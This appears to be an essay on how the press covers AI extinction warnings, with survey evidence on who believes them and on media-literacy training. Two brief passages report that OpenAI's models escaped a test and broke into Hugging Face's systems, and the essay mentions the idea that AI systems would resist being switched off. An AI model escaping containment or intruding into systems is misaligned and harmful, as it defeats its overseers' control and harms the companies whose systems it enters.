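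The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, makes a more useful complaint in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), which is that the media rarely separate what Coxon can know from what he is guessing. Coxon worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, so he can describe how people there think. Hubinger backed him up and, according to Marcus, OpenAI's chief scientist said something similar. But training AI models doesn't make anyone an expert on how a war between people and machines would go. Marcus says he has never seen AI-risk advocates explain convincingly how a superintelligent AI would kill literally everyone.

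Yudkowsky usually answers that someone playing chess against a much stronger computer can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them. The analogy holds only if AI becomes far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs, so a reporter would still need to ask about both conditions.

### Were the critics more careful?

Bode mocks Coxon for spending only four months at Anthropic but leaves out the more than two years he had spent at OpenAI. Marcus thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction but defends him against worse attacks. People had spread falsehoods about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic, possibly taken from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. Someone had described him as an entry-level employee, and a thread had portrayed him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative.

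Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* also contains a careless mistake. It recommends an earlier post, *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao, the other from someone* (Marcus, 2026), but attributes the first warning to "a leading mathematician named Matteo Wong". The mathematician was Terence Tao, and Wong is the journalist who interviewed him for *The Atlantic*.

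The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes the more serious allegation that Coxon's resignation was part of an organised media strategy. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he says that he first took the story more or less at face value, but then concluded that Coxon had belonged to the AI-risk movement before joining either company. He does think Coxon's fear is heartfelt. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build human-level AI himself, so he isn't a neutral observer.

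If Goertzel is right about Coxon's earlier ties, reporters missed an important fact. Many readers probably assumed Coxon was an ordinary programmer who became frightened by what he saw at work. If he was already worried when he arrived, his fear is weaker evidence that something inside the companies is alarming. But his fear would be no less sincere, and having belonged to a movement doesn't show that anyone else planned his resignation.

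### Is AI news mainly alarming or mainly promotional?

If AI news is mostly promotional, reporters may be repeating whatever companies tell them, including the warnings. If it is mostly alarming, they may be trying to attract readers, whether or not the companies benefit.

In the years before ChatGPT, coverage was mostly promotional. In a 2018 study for the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of that year. Nearly 60% were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. About 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning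 ones wrote more about ethical problems such as discrimination and privacy.

American coverage was also fairly hopeful. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied thirty years of *New York Times* articles, up to 2016, and found that discussion of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though worry about losing control of it grew in the later years. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues found that five large American newspapers discussed AI's benefits more often than its risks between 2009 and 2018, but tended to discuss the risks in more specific terms.

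Coverage seems to have become more negative after ChatGPT. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which just 13% were about positive uses of AI. It also cites a May 2023 Columbia University study that found extreme depictions of AI, both utopian and dystopian. Weiss-Blatt, the critic of AI-risk campaigners, wrote the article and was looking for evidence of alarm.

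Comparing the 2018 and 2023 figures probably exaggerates the change. The Reuters Institute's researchers studied whole articles, while the 13% comes from headlines, which editors write to attract attention. The danger in a headline may also be that students will cheat in exams.

The figures also don't test the critics' main charge, because the same article can be both alarming and dependent on a company. Researchers would have to record the tone of each article together with the source of its claims. For September 2026, they could take a random sample of articles from several countries and note:

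- whether the article is about extinction or another danger
- who made the alarming claim, and who else the reporter quoted
- whether the article mentions what the speaker or the speaker's employer could gain
- whether an informed sceptic appears, and how far down

Any count of the coverage would need to separate news reports from opinion columns. Scepticism from that month is easy to find, but much of it is in columns. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) appeared in *The Intercept* six days after Coxon resigned, on the same day as Ball's article in *The New World*, a British magazine. There was careful reporting too. In *Démystifier (les logiciels qui tournent avec) l'IA*, Szadkowski (2026) praises an article by Morgane Tual, a colleague at the French newspaper *Le Monde*, that weighed legitimate worries against risks that are still theoretical.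 Axios reported the suspicion of "fear marketing" and the coming share sale almost immediately.

These examples disprove the claim that the whole press accepted the story uncritically. They don't show what a typical person saw, since someone who watched Anderson Cooper interview Coxon on television may never have seen Tual's article.

### Why newsrooms find the story difficult

In the *Irish Times* column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) complains that the coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Some of that is unavoidable, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who both helped invent modern AI, disagree completely about whether it could kill everyone. A general reporter with an afternoon to write the story will not settle the question. Will Knight of *WIRED* told Weiss-Blatt that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind once told him that anybody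 who claims to know what AI will do is wrong.

Financial incentives make the problem worse. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in Freethink, argues that shallow or sensational technology stories cost less to produce and often attract more readers, while the best work tends to appear in specialist publications. A *Guardian* writer said in 2023 that his article on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best cases. That is only one pair of articles, but an editor who saw those figures would be tempted to commission more worst-case stories.

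Journalists have a reason to print bad news besides readers' appetite for it. Ryan Heath, then a reporter at Axios, told Weiss-Blatt that congratulating a company on its AI doesn't hold anyone to account. Reporters who cover what might go wrong are often doing what the industry's critics want.

Another explanation is that some influential journalists agree with the industry. In a 2025 Q&A in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the technology critic Max Read said that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest American papers were "unquestionably non-skeptics". He objected particularly to the term "artificial general intelligence", which has no agreed, measurable definition. In his view, journalists who announce that it is coming help AI companies raise money.

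Read is right that reporters should define the term or avoid it. But Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, one of the columnists he criticised, had written that AI was bigger than most people understood. Over the following year and a half, AI improved faster than most forecasters expected, so Roose was right about that. Reporters who agree with the industry are at fault only if they haven't checked whether it is right.

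### What should journalists disclose?

Newton (2026) begins *The AI safety vibe shift* by telling readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Newton then grants that people can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and seeking regulatory capture, but says he still takes the warnings seriously. Readers who think the relationship has influenced him can discount his opinion or look for the same argument from somebody else.

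News organisations have interests too. When Read gave his interview, *The Atlantic* and Vox Media both had deals with OpenAI, while the *New York Times* was suing the company over copyright. Read had written an article about AI for *New York*, a Vox Media magazine, and asked Vox Media to leave it out of the licence. Its lawyers told him they couldn't do that, or tell him how OpenAI would use the article. A publisher may be tempted to treat OpenAI gently if it takes the company's money, or harshly if it is suing. That doesn't prove any article is slanted, but mentioning the deal or the lawsuit would let readers consider the possibility.

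When a story raises the fear of out-of-control AI, Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask and disclose who is giving the warning, which ideas shaped it, and who pays for the speaker's work. She points out that the Future of Life Institute, which many articles treat as a small nonprofit, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. These are good questions, but in that article she directs them only at pessimists. Reporters should also ask them of investors who say that AI is safe.

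### When is it enough to report what someone believes?

Journalists have a good reply to part of the criticism. It is accurate to report that Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, even if he turns out to be badly wrong. If a bank's risk manager announced that the bank might well collapse, a newspaper wouldn't have to audit the bank before reporting the warning. Even Marcus thinks the most important part of the post is Coxon's account of his colleagues' state of mind.

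This defence covers reports that someone holds the belief, but not headlines or interviews that present it as fact. Reporters can also investigate whether the belief is as common as the speaker claims. Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" hold it, while Marcus presumes that it is common at the two companies but not universal. Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. If that is true, it is a serious problem for the sales-pitch theory, because these executives would be hiding the fear that is supposed to sell their products. Reporters can check Coxon's claim by talking to other current and former employees.

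The percentages need checking as well. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo questions where they come from, and thinks insiders are putting numbers on something they cannot calculate. He also warns critics on the left against dismissing the whole story by reflex, because doing so fits their existing assumptions too easily.

A reporter can at least compare Hubinger's number with other researchers' numbers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but 10% is not an unusual estimate in the field. Hubinger's deadline is much more unusual, since none of those questions specified a period as short as ten years. A story that compared only the percentages would make him sound more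 typical than he is.

### What would adequate scrutiny contain?

A reporter covering a warning like Coxon's should distinguish what the speaker has seen firsthand from what they predict. If the speaker gives a probability, the reporter should ask how they arrived at it, what period it covers and what would change their mind. The reporter should also ask what steps would lead from a very capable AI to everyone's death, and which have already happened. The story should mention what the speaker, their employer and the news outlet could gain. It should also quote an informed person who disagrees and indicate roughly how common each view is among researchers, because quoting one person from each side can make a rare opinion seem as common as the opposing one.

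A story about Hubinger could have explained in a few sentences that he works for a company about to sell shares, that his 10% estimate is a personal judgement, and that many AI researchers give similar odds but without his deadline. It could have added that OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems, that nobody died, and that Marcus considers extinction by 2030 a fantasy.

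Reporters should check dismissals of the warnings in the same way. Marcus writes that investors "toss in billions more" every time somebody screams that AI will kill us all. An interviewer could ask him which investors he means and how he knows the warning was the reason.

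## Are people who believe the warnings less media-literate?

Nobody knows, because no published study seems to have measured both media literacy and belief in the dangers of AI. Indirect evidence offers little support for the claim that believers are less media-literate. Americans with and without degrees are about equally likely to see AI as very risky, and people who know less about AI fear it only slightly more. AI researchers who have thought most about human extinction from AI tend to consider it more likely. There is no better evidence that people who dismiss the warnings are media-illiterate.

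### What would support the accusation?

To show that people who believe the warnings are less media-literate, researchers would have to test the media literacy of a large, representative sample, ask whether they believe the warnings, and find that believers score lower than doubters. The gap would also have to remain after adjusting for age, education, politics and news use, because any of these could distort the comparison.

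Age differences alone could make believers look less media-literate than doubters. Eom and colleagues found that 57% of Americans aged 18 to 25 thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. If young people also averaged 12 out of 20 on a test of how newsrooms work, and older people 14, believers would score lower than doubters because more of them are young, even if believers and doubters of the same age did equally well. Politics could mislead researchers in the same way, since YouGov finds that liberals now worry much more than conservatives that AI will end humanity. News use could instead hide a real gap, because people who follow the news closely probably know more about the media and have also seen more warnings.

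The result would also depend on what counts as believing, since far more Americans say they are concerned about extinction than think it likely. The critics presumably mean people who think it likely, or perhaps people who trust what the companies say about their own products.

Even if a gap remained after all this, it would show only that believers are worse at judging media on average. They might still be right about AI, and poor media literacy might not be the reason they believe the warnings.

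### Why self-ratings mislead

The easiest way to measure media literacy is to ask people to rate themselves, for example on how well they can spot bias in a news story. Researchers can also use tests with right and wrong answers. Some cover knowledge, such as how American news organisations make money, and others set practical tasks. In 2021 Joel Breakstone and colleagues at Stanford reported how 3,446 American high-school students did on a set of these tasks. One task was to evaluate a website about climate change that had ties to the fossil-fuel industry. Although the students could search the internet, 96% didn't consider why those ties might make the site less credible. Critics accuse people who believe AI companies' warnings of overlooking the same kind of vested interest, so a task like this would be a good way to test the accusation.

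Self-ratings are a poor measure of media literacy because people who judge news badly often don't know it. Benjamin Lyons and colleagues (2021) asked more than 8,000 Americans to tell real headlines from false ones and to guess how their ability compared with other people's. About three in four overrated themselves, and on average respondents placed themselves 22 percentiles too high. S. Mo Jones-Jang and colleagues (2021) compared four kinds of literacy and found that only information literacy, the ability to find and evaluate information, helped people identify false stories. They suspected that the other three showed no benefit partly because literacy scales often rely on self-ratings.

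Self-rating questionnaires can also classify people who doubt AI warnings as media-literate simply because they doubt. Someone who dismisses the warnings as marketing will agree that they question what they read, and so will someone who thinks every newspaper lies. Good tests avoid this problem by measuring discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. They include true stories, which someone who disbelieves everything will get wrong.

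Nobody can write a test of discernment about extinction, because nobody knows the right answers. Researchers would have to test people's discernment on other subjects and then see whether it correlates with belief in AI risk.

### The closest studies so far

In 2017, Stephanie Craft, Seth Ashley and Adam Maksl found that Americans who knew more about how the news media work were less likely to endorse conspiracy theories, including those that suited their own politics. This result may not carry over to AI warnings. A critic who sees talk of AI doom as a kind of conspiracy theory might expect it to, but leading researchers disagree about whether AI could kill everyone, and there is no such disagreement about the usual conspiracy theories.

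*Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”* is closer in subject. It uses a survey of 981 American adults to compare how well trust, ways of coping with a perceived threat, media use and knowledge explain people's opinions about AI. Trust predicted opinions best, followed by coping. However, media use is a poor measure of media literacy, because a person can watch a lot of news and judge it badly.

### Do education and knowledge of AI reduce worry?

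Education is a rough substitute for media literacy, since people with more schooling tend to do better on tests of it. If believers were mostly people who can't evaluate a message, worry should fall as education rises. The survey by Eom and colleagues shows no such fall:

| Education | AI very or extremely risky for society | AI very or extremely beneficial for society |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 48.3% | 20.8% |
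| Some college | 49.2% | 26.2% |
| Four-year degree or more | 48.1% | 27.8% |

More educated people were more hopeful about AI's benefits but no less worried about its risks. The question covered every kind of risk, though, so people with different levels of education may have had different risks in mind, such as deepfakes or killer robots.

Travis M. had 403 Americans rate 16 worries about AI in October 2025 for *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study published by the website Clearer Thinking. One was superintelligence, which participants were told "could mean the end of all life on earth" if it went wrong. It ranked 13th. Worry about superintelligence correlated with only one of the personal traits in the study, spirituality, and only weakly (0.20). Neither education nor knowledge of AI predicted people's overall concern, and all the traits together explained just 8% of the variation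 in it. But participants rated their own knowledge, so people who overrated themselves could have hidden a real difference. A sample of this size would also miss a correlation as weak as 0.1 about half the time.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier studies in which people with more technological competence or more experience of AI trusted it more. Critics of the warnings can reasonably cite this as a sign that ignorance makes people more afraid of AI. But someone can trust an AI system to read an X-ray and still fear what a far more capable one might do.

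Using AI doesn't seem to remove people's worries either. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults had used a chatbot or similar tool in the past week, and that 69% expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. At least a third of adults must therefore be in both groups. This doesn't show whether users worry more or less than non-users, and expecting weaker bonds is a much milder worry than expecting extinction.

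### Fear, awe and a test of AI knowledge

The best evidence on what people actually know about AI comes from *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025). Tully, Longoni and Appel criticised earlier researchers for relying on self-ratings, and wrote multiple-choice tests instead. Across seven studies, people who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it. Tully and colleagues' explanation is that AI seems more magical to people who know less about it. Someone who doesn't know how a program predicts which jokes are funny may feel awe that a machine has a sense of humour, while someone who knows about pattern-matching is less impressed.

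Their fifth study, of 1,000 people, also measured fear. Participants took a 17-question test and rated four fears on a seven-point scale, including that AI "will turn against humans". Those who knew less were more afraid:

| For each extra correct answer | Change on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|
| Fear of AI's effect on humanity | −0.09 |
| Seeing AI as magical | −0.13 |
| Feeling awe at AI | −0.14 |
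| Willingness to adopt AI | −0.04 |
| Belief that AI is capable | +0.07 |

Customers who find AI magical, fear it and want to buy it look very much like the gullible people a critic of the warnings would have in mind. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) notes that stressing AI's "magic" can encourage people to adopt it but may also make them overestimate it.

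The details fit the sales-pitch theory less well. In that theory, people fear AI because companies have convinced them that it is enormously capable. But the people who knew least about AI were the most afraid and also rated it as less capable, at least at tasks such as driving a car or writing a news article. They apparently wanted AI products in spite of their fear, since the link between low knowledge and interest grew stronger when Tully and colleagues adjusted for fear and for beliefs about AI's capability.

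The effect on fear was also tiny. Someone who answered five more questions correctly would score less than half a point lower on the fear scale, and the published statistics imply that test scores account for only about 1% of the differences in fear. That figure isn't adjusted for age, education or politics. Only one of the four fears was about AI attacking people; the others included people losing the ability to connect with one another. The test also covered AI, so a skilled media critic who had never read about algorithms could have failed it.

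Tully and colleagues also found that people are bad at guessing who is drawn to AI. In each of four groups they polled, between 64% and 74% wrongly predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they asked at a large European insurer would have aimed AI products at more knowledgeable customers. If executives can misjudge their own market, critics and campaigners could easily be wrong about who believes an extinction warning.

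### Why knowledge explains so little

The link between knowledge and opinion is also weak for science in general. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined nearly 200 national surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more about science tended to think only slightly better of it. The average correlation was below 0.1, which leaves about 99% of the differences in attitude unexplained.

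Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) tested 1,540 Americans on science and numeracy and asked them how serious a risk climate change was. High scorers were slightly less worried on average than low scorers, though they should have been more worried if ignorance were the reason for people's indifference. They were also more divided. Among people with egalitarian, communal values, high scorers worried somewhat more than low scorers, while among people with hierarchical, individualist values they worried less. Kahan thinks people use their knowledge to defend what their own group believes.

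Something similar could happen with AI now that liberals and conservatives disagree more about extinction. Media literacy might help liberals find better reasons to believe the warnings and help conservatives find better reasons to call them hype. Researchers who reported only the average across the whole sample would find no relationship and miss both effects, so they should also compare people within each political group.

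### What do AI researchers believe?

AI researchers don't generally reject the warnings, which suggests that people don't believe them simply out of ignorance about AI. However, most researchers don't rank extinction as their top concern.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a University College London survey. Researchers were asked what one thing worried them most about AI, and only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Researchers were also much more positive about AI than the British public. Only 9% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public in a 2023 survey. But both groups chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

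The 3.4% doesn't measure how many researchers believe that AI could cause extinction. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance could still name cybercrime, because it is already happening. Another 4% of answers concerned alignment and control, and 1% concerned people losing their power over events. The survey was conducted in June and July 2024, two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and only 7.6% of the people invited responded. Jack Stilgoe, one of the researchers who ran it, has warned that talk of extinction may be a smokescreen for present harms. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise Katja Grace's 2023 survey, in which many researchers gave extinction at least a 10% chance, because an organisation focused on existential risk ran it and asked for probabilities that hide how uncertain people are.

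O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and about half of the researchers thought so. Among those who did, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% named hype. Among those who didn't, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype. They all work on AI, so their disagreement seems to come from different expectations about the technology rather than differences in media literacy.

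Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, seems at first to suggest that the doubters are the ignorant ones. In it, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Others knew a little about it, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea, central to the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous, that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off.

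Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so knowing the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample from an AI safety fellowship, which attracts people who are already worried and teaches them such terms. The most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others.

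Grace's survey has a comparable result. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers who had thought a lot about whether AI could cause extinction gave it a median chance of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Whether they worked in industry or at a university made hardly any difference. Critics and AI-risk advocates can both make use of all these figures:

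| Result | What a critic can say | What an AI-risk advocate can say |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% of answers named existential risk as the main worry | People who know AI best worry about other things | A person can fear extinction without naming it first |
| 78% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | That is easy to agree with, and 43% of the same experts called the risks overstated | Most experts don't regard the subject as science fiction |
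| 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well | It is the jargon of a small movement | Many sceptical experts haven't met the main argument |
| Researchers who had thought more gave higher odds | Worried people choose to think about it | The argument persuades people who examine it |

The critic is right that the survey behind the last result can't show whether thinking caused the worry or the worry caused the thinking. Either way, the result doesn't fit the picture of believers as people who have never given the matter much thought. The second result is weaker than advocates often make it sound. Since 78% and 43% add up to 121%, at least a fifth of Field's experts thought both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are generally overstated.

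### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a small study, compared the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes for questions. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

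| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The pattern in the table fits two explanations. A critic can say that newcomers fell for a persuasive speaker and experts didn't. Someone who shares Soares's view can say that newcomers changed their minds because the arguments were new to them, while experts had already heard them. Before the talk, people who knew the topic well gave about the same estimates as people who didn't, which makes it harder to argue that people become less afraid as they learn more.

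These groups are too small to support firm conclusions. The 60% is nine people and the 20% is two. If those two experts were each as likely to move up as down, both would move down by chance a quarter of the time. Attendees rated their own expertise only after the event, and the talk could have changed how much they thought they knew. They had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already around 50% before it began. Half of the roughly 180 attendees aren't in the results.

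The study had no control group either. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their estimates because it obviously followed a talk about danger. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, but they were also the moderator and the speaker, so they had a stake in the evening going well. A better experiment would send half of the newcomers to an equally good talk by a sceptic. If their estimates fell as much as the others' rose, that would suggest newcomers are easy to persuade in either direction rather than especially receptive to warnings.

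### Why each side thinks the other has been fooled

There is little evidence that believers or doubters are bad at judging media, yet both sides feel so sure. Psychologists have some good explanations for this, which apply to both.

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media messages influence other people more than oneself. He began with a story from the Second World War. Japanese planes dropped leaflets on Iwo Jima urging black American soldiers not to risk their lives for white men. The next day their white officers withdrew the unit because they assumed that the soldiers would believe the leaflets. Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflets had affected the soldiers.

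Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi (2023) found the same assumption behind fears of misinformation. In their survey of about 1,200 people in Britain and the United States, the best predictor of seeing misinformation as especially dangerous was the belief that other people are more easily fooled than oneself, particularly distant strangers rather than friends and family. Those who worried most were also more willing to like and share alarming stories about misinformation. By analogy, someone who fears that the public has been fooled into believing AI doom, or that the industry has made the public complacent, may share an article that supports that fear without checking it.

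In the survey by Rainie and Anderson, 55% of Americans weren't confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically as AI advances, and only 15% were. The survey doesn't properly test the third-person effect, because respondents didn't answer the same question about themselves. Some did criticize their own habits, and 39% of chatbot users said they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers.

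AI researchers seem to share this low opinion of the public. In the University College London survey, 5.4% of answers named the public's poor understanding of AI as the main worry, more than named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against blaming public mistrust of new technology on ignorance. They point out that scientists and policymakers have often done this, and that social research has found the explanation flawed.

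The third-person effect explains why people think others are gullible, and naive cynicism, which Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich described in 1999, explains why they think others are self-serving. In one of their studies, husbands and wives estimated their own share of the responsibility for good and bad things in the marriage, such as saving money or causing arguments, and predicted what their partner would claim. They expected their partner to claim too much responsibility for the good things and too little for the bad. But people tended to claim too much for both, probably because they remembered their own actions better.

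A critic who expects an AI executive to say whatever raises the share price, and an advocate who expects every sceptic to be protecting an investment, may be making the same mistake as the couples in Kruger and Gilovich's study. The couples were not selling shares, and some cynicism about people who are is sensible. The mistake is to assume that everyone who disagrees is biased without checking whether they are.

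These findings show that a strong feeling that other people have been fooled is poor evidence that they have been, though some people may still be gullible.

### Are people who dismiss the warnings illiterate?

Supporters of this accusation would also need to show that people who dismiss the warnings score lower on a media literacy test, and that the gap remains after the same adjustments. Nobody seems to have shown this either.

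Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety, rather than because they reject its premises. But the passages he gave his experts to read, most of them warnings, hardly changed their opinions. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, reading the arguments should have changed more of their minds. The sample was small and the passages were brief, so this is only modest evidence against his explanation.

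Believers and dismissers can also be equally careless about a speaker's motives. A dismisser might notice Anthropic's coming share sale but overlook the shares Coxon gave up, while a believer might notice that he gave them up but overlook his remaining stake in OpenAI.

A pollster could test both accusations in one survey. It would need a short knowledge test, the usual questions about extinction, and two messages to evaluate, one from an AI executive warning of catastrophe and one from an AI investor calling the danger nonsense. Participants would have a few minutes to look up each speaker and what they stood to gain. If believers checked only the investor and dismissers checked only the executive, both accusations would be true, because each group would have failed to check the speaker it agreed with.

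## Does media-literacy training make people better judges of such warnings?

If people believe AI warnings because they lack media literacy, teaching it should make them better judges of those warnings. Most trials do find that training helps people tell true news from false, but some of the improvement may only reflect increased doubt. Teachers don't know whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so they can't teach people the answer, but a good course can teach them to check who is giving a warning, what that person gains and what has happened so far.

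### Doubting more and judging better

Training can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling true stories from false ones. The numbers in this table are illustrative. The last column counts both the true stories people reject and the false ones they believe, assuming that 90 of every 100 stories they read are true.

| | True stories believed | False stories believed | Gap | Mistakes per 100 stories |
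|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 30 |
| After training that adds doubt | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 46 |
| After training that improves discernment | 70% | 15% | 55 points | 28.5 |

The training that adds doubt leaves the gap between belief in true and false stories, a simple measure of discernment, unchanged at 40 points. People also make many more mistakes than before, because most of what they read is true and they now reject half of it. A researcher who looked only at false stories would still prefer this training, because it cuts belief in them to 10%.

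The gap is only a rough measure, and *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, by Altay and Pfänder, objects that it mixes up skill and suspicion. They prefer signal detection theory, which the psychologist Stafford traces in *Helping people spot misinformation* to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who calls every blip a plane will never miss one but will raise many false alarms. The theory therefore estimates separately how well people tell true from false and how readily they give one answer or the other.

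Suppose a trusting reader believes 90% of true stories and 59% of false ones, a gap of 31 points. If she becomes more suspicious but no more skilful, the standard version of the theory predicts that she will believe about 70% of true stories and 30% of false ones. Her gap has grown to 40 points, so she appears to have improved. If she becomes still more suspicious, she will believe about 50% and 15%, and the gap will shrink to 35. By the same theory, people who went from 70% and 30% to 50% and 10% would have gained a little skill, even though their gap stayed at 40 points. Researchers can therefore agree on all the percentages and still disagree about whether a course worked.

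### What the trials found

Jeong, Cho and Hwang (2012), in *Media Literacy Interventions*, combined results from 51 media-literacy programmes and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations (d = 0.37), which means that the average trained person scored higher than about 64% of untrained people. Programmes with more sessions had larger effects. However, the outcomes included criticism of the media as well as knowledge about them, so a programme could do well by making people more critical, whether or not the criticism was fair.

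*Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 49 experiments with 81,155 participants, addresses this question more directly. It found an effect size of 0.76 on discernment and 0.27 on belief in misinformation. The first is the best single number in favour of training, and would put the average trained person ahead of about 78% of untrained people. But how much of that effect reflects skill depends on how each experiment measured discernment.

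The best-known trial tested tips modelled on ones that Facebook had shown to people in 14 countries. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, Guess and colleagues (2020) found that the tips reduced belief in both false and mainstream headlines. Belief in false headlines fell more, so discernment, the gap between belief in mainstream headlines and belief in false ones, rose by 26.5% in a representative American sample and by 17.5% among highly educated Indians recruited online. These are percentages of the original gap, so a rise of 26.5% would turn a gap of 40 points into one of about 51. The tips had no effect in a largely rural area of northern India, where far fewer people used social media.

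*A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that tips of this kind also made American adults more sceptical of cancer news, both accurate and inaccurate. Cancer news is a better comparison for AI warnings than political gossip, because people may die if they dismiss a true warning about cancer.

Emma Hoes, who also worked on the distraction experiments, and colleagues examined this side effect in a 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* article. They showed more than 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two mock Facebook posts each. Some saw tips on spotting false stories, some saw tips on spotting political bias, and others saw fact-checks or news about misinformation. Everyone then rated three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale.

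Most of the posts that reduced belief in false claims, including the fact-checks, also reduced belief in true ones in at least one country. In the United States, tips on false stories lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 points and had no clear effect on belief in true ones. Tips on bias lowered belief in true claims by 0.10 points in the United States and 0.16 points in Poland, with no clear effect on belief in false ones in either country. Nothing had a clear effect in Hong Kong, and neither kind of tip reliably improved discernment anywhere.

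The result for bias is awkward for critics of AI-risk warnings, who mostly want people to look for a speaker's bias. But two social media posts produced only a small effect, and when the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had vanished. The bias studied was also political slant, which is different from a company's wish to sell shares.

Teachers may avoid the side effect by also showing people what to trust. In *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust*, Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024) gave 3,919 Americans tips that encouraged scepticism, tips that encouraged trust in reliable news, or a mixture. All three improved discernment by similar amounts. The mixture worked best when three-quarters of the news was true, which Altay and colleagues consider the most realistic proportion they tested. A lesson on AI warnings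 built this way would teach people to recognise both good evidence of danger and sales pitches.

### Do people gain skill or only suspicion?

Two recent meta-analyses used signal detection theory to separate people's skill at telling misinformation from reliable information from their general suspicion, and their results conflict. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants on inoculation, which warns people about manipulative techniques and shows them examples, often through a game or a short video. It found that both games and videos made people better at telling the two apart without making them more suspicious overall.

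*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. In its main analysis, neither media-literacy training nor inoculation made people better at telling true information from false, and both made them more likely to call information false. An additional analysis found that people were better at telling the two apart after three to four weeks, but they were also still more suspicious.

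Stafford offers one possible explanation. Simchon and colleagues used only experiments by their own extended research group, so any flaw those experiments share would affect the whole result. For instance, if the false stories were unrealistically easy to spot, people could learn to recognise them without getting any better at judging real news. Stafford doesn't know of any such flaw, and he still thinks inoculation is more effective than he did before the new analysis.

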